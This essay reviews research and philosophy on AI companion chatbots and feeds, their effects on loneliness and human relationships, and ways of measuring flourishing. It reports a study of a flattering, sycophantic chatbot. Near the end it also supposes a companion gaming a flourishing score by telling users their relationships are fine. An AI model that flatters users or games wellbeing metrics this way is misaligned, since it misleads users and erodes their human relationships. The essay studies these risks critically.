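Folk favours displacement as an explanation of the panel results. He thinks people talk to AI instead of a person who would have been more rewarding, 404 Media reports. The woman who talked to a chatbot at the hour when she used to ring her brother would be an example. The table from the 15-minute experiment doesn't show much immediate harm from this, since the chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness about equally. The harm could appear later, as it apparently did in Li's trial, because a brother can ring back, remember her birthday or come to stay.

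Trials provide good evidence against rapid harm from light use of companions, but poor evidence about heavy use. Li's trial found no sign that students with a chatbot became lonelier than those with a journal. Fang and colleagues did measure how much people socialised, but they compared different kinds of chatbot with each other, not with having no chatbot. Most assigned conversations are also short, and a quarter of an hour a day leaves plenty of time for friends, whereas some Character.AI users spend more than three hours a day on the site.

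Firmer evidence supports the view that lonely people seek companions. Character.AI users with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. Using a broader measure, Folk and Dunn found that low connection came before increased use. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research in which students tended to start supportive conversations with chatbots when lonely or in a bad mood. Those who often used chatbots socially did not necessarily become lonelier over time.

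This explanation is probably at least partly true, and it is enough by itself to produce much of the correlation in surveys. But it is compatible with displacement, since a person can turn to a chatbot because she is lonely and then see her friends even less.

Whether such a loop matters depends on how strong both links are. Suppose that each extra point of loneliness leads a person to spend a more hours a week with a companion, and each of those hours changes her loneliness by b points. If a bereavement raises her loneliness by S points, the total rise once the loop has settled is

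S ÷ (1 − ab), provided that ab is less than 1.

Let S be 10 and a be 0.5. If each hour with the companion adds 0.2 points to her loneliness (b = 0.2), ab is 0.1 and her loneliness rises by 11.1 points, only slightly more than the 10 points it would have risen without the companion. If each hour adds 1 point, it rises by 20. If each hour takes away 0.2 points, it rises by only 9.1. Researchers have some evidence that a is positive, but they don't know how large b is, or whether it has the same sign for everyone.

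Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) raises the possibility of a vicious circle of this kind. In the Character.AI follow-up, people who used chatbots for companionship at the start used them more intensively a year later, which fits the circle in one respect. But the researchers did not use the main models to test whether low wellbeing at the start led to heavier use, so the models cover only part of the circle. To estimate both links, researchers would need to ask about use, time with others and loneliness in every survey, perhaps every month.

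### Practice for human contact

A companion might also help people spend time with others. Someone who finds conversation frightening could use a chatbot to practice asking a colleague to lunch, and the chatbot could suggest that she actually ask.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. Some had used a companion to rehearse social situations or grown more confident with people, and some valued having a safe place to express themselves. But users also described relying on the companion too much and withdrawing from others. Interviews can show that both happen, but not how often.

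Yuan and colleagues also studied Reddit posts by people who said they used Replika, from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. They compared them with similar Reddit users who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI. The Replika users' language came to focus more on relationships between people. This could mean they became more interested in others, but it could also reflect posts about the companion itself, since users often write about a Replika as if it were a person.

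Their posts also contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching people on their earlier posts makes the groups more comparable, but it can't remove the effect of whatever led someone to try Replika that month. People who join a forum where others discuss being lonely may also become more willing to say they are lonely.

Flourish is the clearest attempt to build this kind of encouragement into an app. Cachia and colleagues suspect that students became less lonely partly because the app prompted them to do things with other people, but the benefit could have come from the conversations or from having a new app. The researchers could test this by randomly giving some students a version with the same chatbot but no social activities.

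Companions could help users practice for contact with other people, but we shouldn't expect them to do so by default. A company that tunes its chatbot for engagement has little reason to encourage users to stop chatting and call a friend.

### Flattery and the effort of being understood

A companion might make people less satisfied with their friends without changing how often they see them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with a chatbot that readily agreed with users.

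In one study, 592 Americans described a personal problem and named a friend, relative or romantic partner they would normally take it to. They then discussed the problem with either the flattering chatbot or a neutral one, which presented several points of view without taking sides. Those who talked with the flattering chatbot expected to need 0.18σ more effort to make their confidant understand them, and felt 0.26σ more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were somewhat larger when people who had named a romantic partner were left out.

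Participants reported these expectations just after a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues did not observe whether people then avoided their confidant, or whether talking to the confidant was in fact harder work. Someone who feels she has talked about a problem enough may also be right, and not calling a friend about it would save the friend time.

The researchers also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. A control group used no chatbot. Satisfaction with social life averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

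The researchers attribute the difference in satisfaction to people judging their friends against the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by those in their lives than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the flattering group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. People in the flattering group did not feel significantly less understood by others than people in the neutral group did, so the gap was apparently narrower mainly because they felt better understood by the chatbot.

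This is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than the paper's title suggests. The questions about social satisfaction were in the weekly surveys, and the control group answered only the first and last surveys, so we can't tell whether the flattering chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The researchers also chose topics where people were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and flattery is probably less of a problem in casual conversations, such as those about a film.

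Still, when 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick their chatbot's manner would therefore not solve the problem, if it is one.

The study also shows that researchers should measure how people feel about their time together, as well as whether companions displace it. Two friends might still meet every Thursday after one of them has begun to find the other's questions tiresome.

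### Who gains and who loses

People who would otherwise be alone probably have the most to gain from a companion. Companions showed the largest short-term benefits when compared with doing nothing, which may be a realistic comparison for someone who is housebound. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial and a co-author of the year-long panel, thinks companions might be valuable for isolated older people. First-year students are surrounded by potential friends, so their results may not apply to older people who have outlived most of their friends.

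This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. If companions made up for missing friends, having few friends should be less strongly linked to low wellbeing among people who use chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in their first survey. That doesn't settle the question, because among people with few friends, the unhappiest may be the most likely to look for a companion. The effects of Flourish did not vary significantly with students' initial mental health, but the trial was too small to detect modest differences.

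In surveys, the people who fare worst use a companion intensively, confide in it a great deal and have few people to turn to. Stanford HAI points out that confiding in other people, by contrast, tends to go with higher wellbeing. The difference may arise because a chatbot can't confide in return, or because people with serious troubles have more to confide. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were more emotionally dependent on it, but this too was a correlation.

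People with plenty of friends may also be at risk. The effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, and someone with a full social life has more contact for a companion to displace. It matters which person an AI replaces and how often, whether or not it can be a friend.

Looking for the unhappiest users is therefore a poor way to find the people whom companions harm. Suppose a widower who speaks to nobody all week rates his loneliness at 70 out of 100, and a companion lowers it to 65. The woman who gave up calls to her brother might go from 30 to 40. A survey taken afterwards would show a lonely man and a fairly contented woman, although the companion helped him and harmed her.

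## Judging feeds and companions by accounts of a worthwhile life

The same app might ease a widower's loneliness and lead another user to stop calling her brother. Researchers can measure how each life changed, but nobody can judge the app without a view about which changes matter. The accounts of worthwhile activity provide such views, and three cases show how much they differ.

After a late shift, a woman laughs at an hour of slapstick videos and remembers none of them the next day. A man's feed shows him a clip of someone cutting a dovetail joint, so he borrows a saw and joins a Saturday workshop, and a year later he has made a table. Another woman, whose father is ill, talks with a chatbot companion for half an hour every night. She knows it is software, and the conversations comfort her.

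| Account | Hour of videos | Woodworking | Nightly talk with a companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good, since she enjoyed it | Good if the pleasure outweighs the frustration | Good if she feels better overall |
| Desire fulfilment (Parfit) | Good if she wants evenings like this in her life | Good if he wants to be someone who makes things | Depends on whether she wants comfort or wants someone to care about her |
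| Value fulfilment (Tiberius) | Modestly good if the rest helps her with what she values | Good if it suits him and leaves room for his other values | Good if it helps her support her father, bad if it crowds out her family |
| Objective list | Little value beyond the pleasure | Good for the skill and knowledge | Some self-knowledge, but friendship only if a chatbot can be a friend |
| Perfectionism and achievement (Hurka, Bradford) | Almost no value | Very good | Good only as far as she does some hard thinking |
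| Practices and focal practices (MacIntyre, Borgmann) | Almost no value | Very good | Little value compared with talking to her family |
| Meaning (Wolf) | Harmless, but adds no meaning | Good if he loves it | Good if it expresses her love for her father |
| Self-determination theory | Depends on whether she chose to keep watching | Good for competence, and for relatedness at the workshop | Good for autonomy, uncertain for relatedness |

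The woodworking does well on every account in the table. A hedonist has the most doubts, because beginners often split the wood and get frustrated. Whether the feed deserves credit is a separate question, since the clip added nothing if the man was about to sign up for the workshop anyway.

None of these theories makes it wrong to spend an hour laughing at slapstick videos when tired. They differ once the hour becomes a habit. An hour every evening adds up to 365 hours a year, or about 46 eight-hour days. A hedonist would still approve if the viewer had nothing more enjoyable to do, while a perfectionist would point out that she could have learned something difficult in that time. On Parfit's view, it depends on whether she wants a life with that many such evenings. She may never have considered this, because she only ever decides whether to watch the next video.

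The accounts disagree about even a single evening with the companion. If the woman uses the conversation to work out what to say to her father in hospital, Wolf could count it as part of loving him. But if she comes back for the chatbot itself, Wolf would ask whether the chatbot is worth loving.

Some of these verdicts would change with the facts. If the first woman meant to watch for only ten minutes, it is doubtful that she watched willingly, and if the videos cut into her sleep, a hedonist would count the next day's tiredness against them. If the man only watches other people cut joints, a perfectionist would see almost no value in it. If he posts his work online and starts making whatever gets the most likes, he may be a victim of value capture. A companion that agrees with everything the second woman says is unlikely to help her decide about her father's care. But a hedonist and a perfectionist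 could know every fact about the hour of slapstick and still disagree about its worth.

### Attention and autonomy

Critics of the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's attention and sell it to advertisers, object to how companies get someone to spend an hour on their products. This objection can apply even if the person enjoyed the hour.

James Williams, a former Google employee, argues in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) that distraction can not only interrupt tasks but also stop people from living by their longer-term goals, and eventually weaken the capacities for reflection that they need to set goals at all. Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue in *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021) that companies wrong users by addicting them to social media. They consider this exploitative and demeaning as well as harmful, partly because a platform uses people's own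 behaviour to make itself harder for them to stop using.

The addiction criticism applies to some users much more than others. In the 2020 experiment on digital addiction, self-control problems added very little to some participants' use and a great deal to others'. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) makes a broader criticism that would apply to every user, arguing that recommenders inherently reduce people to measurable profiles and narrow what they might become. The woodworking clip is hard to reconcile with this view. It may well have reached the man because software predicted that he would keep watching, yet it widened his life. Williams could say that the clip served goals the man accepts on reflection, but anyone who objects to the method itself would have to object to the clip too.

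Critics also disagree about who should act. Aylsworth and Castro argue in *Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?* (2021) that people have a moral duty to protect their own autonomy, and so to be deliberate about how they use their phones. Docherty and Biega, in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022), object to making self-control the main safeguard, because this excuses platforms and ignores the circumstances in which people live. These positions are compatible, since a person can have a duty to resist something that a company has a duty not to do, although putting the phone away is much easier for people who have somewhere pleasant to go.

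### Whether a companion can be a friend

The philosopher John Danaher wrote the best-known defence of friendship with machines. In an early version, published by the emerging-technology think tank IEET, he follows Aristotle in distinguishing friendships based on usefulness, friendships based on pleasure, and virtue friendships, in which people share values and improve each other. He says philosophers often require virtue friends to share values and concerns, present themselves honestly, be on an equal footing, and meet in varied circumstances.

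A chatbot seems to fail at least the conditions of shared concern and honesty, because it apparently has no concerns and a company designed its personality. Danaher replies that future machines might have inner lives. He also thinks it may not matter if they don't, because we can't observe a human friend's inner life either, only their behaviour. On his view, a robot that behaved just as well would meet the conditions just as well. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) argues from this that we can reasonably consider robots our virtue friends. Danaher thought the robots of the time fell short, though this is less obvious of how today's chatbots converse.

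Sven Nyholm objects, in *Humans and Robots* (2020), that we care about the attitudes behind a friend's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Danaher can answer that behaviour is our only evidence of those attitudes. But the same behaviour can be strong evidence from one source and weak evidence from another:

strength of evidence = P(behaviour if the friend cares) ÷ P(behaviour if the friend doesn't care).

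Suppose a friend rings every evening while your father is ill. Someone who cares might do this with probability 0.8, and someone who doesn't with probability 0.1, so the calls multiply the odds that the friend cares by 8. A companion that a company has trained to send warm messages would send them whether or not it cared. If the probability is 0.99 either way, the messages leave the odds unchanged. Chatbots may still care about people, but their kindness is poor evidence that they do.

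In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) makes the classic case against artificial companions. He was writing about AIBO, a robot dog Sony advertised as "a friend for life". He argues that sharing an experience with someone requires them to experience it too, which a robot doesn't, so most of the benefit of owning one depends on mistaking it, perhaps unconsciously, for a real animal. He thinks we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately, and that it is wrong to make products that rely on this delusion.

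Danaher doubts that anyone is deceived if everything a robot does is consistent with caring. A simpler reply is that users of companion apps generally know they are talking to an AI. Hornsby describes some relationships with robots as quasi-friendships, in which people imagine that the conditions of friendship are met. On this view, a user need not be any more deluded than someone who cries at a film. Sætra, however, argues in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* that people consciously treat social robots as tools but unconsciously respond to them as partners, which he calls partial deception.

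The 15-minute experiment described earlier partly supports Hornsby. People who knew they were texting a chatbot got about two-thirds as much relief from loneliness as those who thought it was a person. Much of the relief therefore did not depend on a false belief. But the groups were small, and the people who were fooled were lonelier to begin with. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) object to deception mainly for its harmful effects, such as misplaced trust. Those effects seem a better basis for regulation than a duty to oneself, because a regulator can check whether people trust a companion with decisions it handles badly.

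The lack of reciprocity is harder to answer. Sparrow points out that a pet's demands are part of what makes it rewarding, since people can only be kind to something that has needs. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) gives the example of someone who picks a friend up from the airport although she dislikes driving. An AI companion doesn't need such favours. This lack of give and take may be one reason why, in the student trial described earlier, only texting another student reduced loneliness.

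Danaher's fallback position avoids most of these problems. Friendships of pleasure and usefulness don't have to be mutual, and they are still worth having. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* similarly argues that friendship comes in degrees and that people can already have some degree of it with social robots. The woman with the companion doesn't need a virtue friend every night, but the fallback does depend on her having other friends, or at least on the companion not making her less likely to find them.

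Danaher considers this worry in the case of older people, and thinks it fanciful that anyone would force them to interact only with robots. He suggests that a robot's help could even put a frail person on a more equal footing with her relatives. But *In the Hands of Machines* (2006), by Sparrow and a co-author, argues that economic pressure on care homes would reduce human contact without anyone intending it. Both views could be right, but about different robots. A robot that helps a resident wash might leave her daughter more time to talk with her, while a robot that chats with the resident might make the daughter feel less guilty about staying away.

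Companions that did care about their users would not necessarily be better. VandenHombergh (2026), in *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship*, argues that befriending such a companion would exploit it, because its makers would have given it the ability to want things and then ensured that it wanted only to be our friend. He compares this to Romeo proposing to Juliet when he knows that her parents raised her to be able to love nobody but him. If both this argument and Sparrow's are right, no kind of artificial friend is acceptable.

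I doubt the comparison would persuade most dog owners. Breeders have selected dogs for centuries to want human company, and few people think accepting that company is exploitative. VandenHombergh could reply that a dog's wants are less sophisticated than those of a companion that can sincerely say "I love you". The argument is therefore strongest for machines that are very like people, and it gives no reason to avoid a companion that feels nothing.

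### Frameworks for assessing technology

Companies and regulators need something more practical than a verdict on each case. Avigail Ferdman's *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances* adapts perfectionism for this purpose. Under this approach, a technology is judged by whether it makes it easier or harder for people to exercise their capacities to know, create, be sociable, use their bodies and exercise their will. The feed that led to the woodshop helped with most of these. The approach identifies what to look for but doesn't provide a way to score it.

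Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Richard Ryan published METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), a framework based on self-determination theory, in 2018. It covers autonomy, competence and relatedness at several levels, from a person's reasons for adopting a product, through its interface and tasks, to her life as a whole and society. Separating the levels is useful because they can conflict. For example, a companion might make someone feel capable and understood during a conversation but leave her feeling less close to the people in her life.

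VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the person's surroundings. They measure it with 12 questions, two on each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. One of the questions on meaning closely resembles the ONS question about whether the things people do are worthwhile. Most trials of companions have not included the ONS question.

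VanderWeele and Teubner recommend randomised trials of AI products and want researchers to consider what else people could have done with their time. They also conclude that companies should stop developing most or all relational chatbots, because these are likely to weaken human relationships. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence from trials, which is fairly reassuring about light use but limited on heavy use.

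Ruan and colleagues propose a measure called Return on Flourishing, which compares the improvement a product causes with its costs, risks and forgone alternatives. They stress that it should count only improvement that would not have happened without the product. They have not yet calibrated its weights or validated the measure, and they say it isn't ready to be a target for AI systems.

### Good answers and changed lives

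Testing a model's answers is much cheaper than following its users. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, developed for Gloo, a technology company that works with churches. Its 1,229 questions cover VanderWeele's six domains plus faith. More than three-quarters have set answers, and the health questions include exam questions on anatomy and medicine. Other language models grade the answers to the open questions, such as requests for advice.

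Each dimension's score is a geometric mean of three parts, namely the set answers, the open answers, and how well replies to questions on other topics serve that dimension. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions:

overall score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7).

OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models tested, with 72 out of 100, but developers have since replaced most of those models. The results are more useful for understanding the test. On character, models averaged 32 on the set questions and 87 on the open ones, while on happiness they averaged 88 and 54. Picking the accepted answer to a moral question is evidently a different ability from writing advice that another model approves of, and neither type of question measures a user's character or happiness.

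A companion could also give a good reply every night for a year and leave someone lonelier, because the harm comes from the number of evenings spent with it rather than from any single reply. The empathetic chatbot in the student trial might well have scored better than the human partners on a test of individual replies, yet it reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal did.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which has contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that developers build AI that actively supports flourishing as well as avoiding harm. It calls for long studies of whether an AI helps a person grow or makes her dependent. Because such studies are slow, it also suggests short-term signs, such as whether she feels more capable or can later do a task alone that the AI first helped her with. These signs are sensible candidates,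 but researchers would first have to show that they predict how people's lives go. Early ratings of warm chatbots, for example, greatly overstated their lasting appeal.

### Paternalism, disagreement and gaming

A company that tunes a feed for flourishing may have to resist what a user asks for in the moment. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a person has agreed to from goals that others impose on her. Many people would probably agree to such guidance, as most participants in the digital addiction experiment did when offered time limits. Every feed needs a default order, so a company can't avoid influencing people, but it can choose defaults that they can easily change. A feed that hides quarrels until the user asks for them is far less paternalistic than a ban on AI companions for adults.

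A government that wants to control what people read could also use the same language. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires recommender systems and generative AI to align with the state's core socialist values. They would rather let many communities and institutions shape AI systems than have one authority define a good life. This reduces the risk of imposing one set of values on everyone. But most people never change their settings, so whoever chooses the defaults still has a lot of power.

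People disagree about what a good life includes, and this affects the scores. VanderWeele treats religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a domain of it, whereas Gloo's benchmark includes faith as a dimension. The o3 model scored 43 on faith, and leaving that dimension out would have raised its overall score from 72 to about 78. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) graded 20 newer models by both general and Christian criteria. Scores were about 17 points lower by the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower on faith. A secular reader might see those lower scores as a sign that the models were behaving properly.

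Dropping religion would not produce neutral criteria either. Docherty and Biega cite a review that found 45 versions of eudaimonic wellbeing and 63 measures of it. Publishing the result for each dimension is better than arguing over the right total, because readers can then apply their own weights. The woodworking case shows that people with different theories of a worthwhile life can still agree about a product, as long as they don't have to agree on the reasons.

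Companies could also learn to game a flourishing score. Meta's team found that training a chatbot could raise its scores from a reward model while people used it less. A companion trained on users' ratings of their relationships might similarly learn to tell people that their relationships were fine. Users might come to believe it, which would be a kind of value capture.

Hilliard and colleagues use a geometric mean so that a high score in one dimension can't make up for a low score in another, but this only partly works. Suppose a product scores 60 on both happiness and relationships, and an update raises happiness to 90 but lowers relationships to 40. The geometric mean is still 60, since √(90 × 40) = √(60 × 60). Ruan and colleagues would instead set limits on losses that apply regardless of gains elsewhere. A company could also leave some measures out of training and let independent researchers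 collect them. Neither step makes gaming impossible, but a company would find it harder to manipulate what a user's brother tells researchers than the answers to its own questionnaire.

### A trial of one companion app

To test whether a companion app improves people's lives, independent researchers could recruit adults who are about to sign up, randomly give half of them the app immediately, and pay the others to wait six months. The waiting group could still use other apps, so the study would compare having the app with what people would otherwise do. The researchers would exclude people in crisis and publish their plan before starting.

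To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people in each group. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, that is 1,570. Suppose, though, that 90% of the app group use a companion and 30% of the waiting group find one elsewhere. The trial then changes whether 60% of people use a companion, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on them appears as a difference of 0.06 between the groups. Detecting that difference takes about 4,360 people in each group, or 5,450 if a fifth drop out. A large app could recruit that many, though most published trials of companions have been far smaller.

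**Time use.** On several random days, participants would report what they did the previous day, with whom, and how enjoyable and worthwhile each activity was. With their consent, phone records would show calls and hours of use. If the waiting group spends 40 minutes a day with friends and family and the app group spends 34, the app displaces six minutes a day of that time.

To measure later endorsement, the trial would ask participants before it starts to write down what they hope to get from a companion. After three and six months, they would reread their answers and say whether they want to spend their evenings the same way for another month. They would answer in the morning rather than during a chat. When the trial ends, they would choose between keeping the app, keeping it with a time limit, and giving it up for a small payment. Some people will endorse a habit simply because they are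 used to it, so their original hopes are worth recording.

**Skills and relationships.** Both groups would answer VanderWeele's 12 questions and say how many people they can confide in. Near the end of the study, the app group would stop using the companion for two weeks. All participants would then raise a difficult subject with a friend or relative. That person would rate how well the conversation went, without knowing which group the participant was in. If the app had helped its users build skills they keep without it, they should do at least as well as the others.

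**Effects on non-users.** Each participant would name two people close to them, and the researchers would ask those people, with their permission, how lonely they feel and how often they hear from the participant. To capture wider effects, a second trial could assign whole student residences. Students who live together tend to resemble one another, so the number of people needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students in each residence and ρ measures how alike they are. With 50 students per residence and a ρ of 0.02, the trial would need about twice as many people.

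Before seeing any results, the company would also commit to limits, such as a maximum loss of five minutes a day with other people. Suppose the app improves mood by 0.1 standard deviations, leaves loneliness unchanged, and 70% of users want to keep it, but it reduces time with other people by six minutes a day, which exceeds the limit. A hedonist who counted only users would approve of the app, but someone who values friendship for its own sake might not.

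The company should then find out which users lost the time. An average loss of six minutes a day could mean that everyone spent slightly less time with friends and family, or that one user in ten lost an hour. In the second case, the company could test a version of the companion that detects when a user has started talking to it at the time she used to call her brother, and suggests that she call him.
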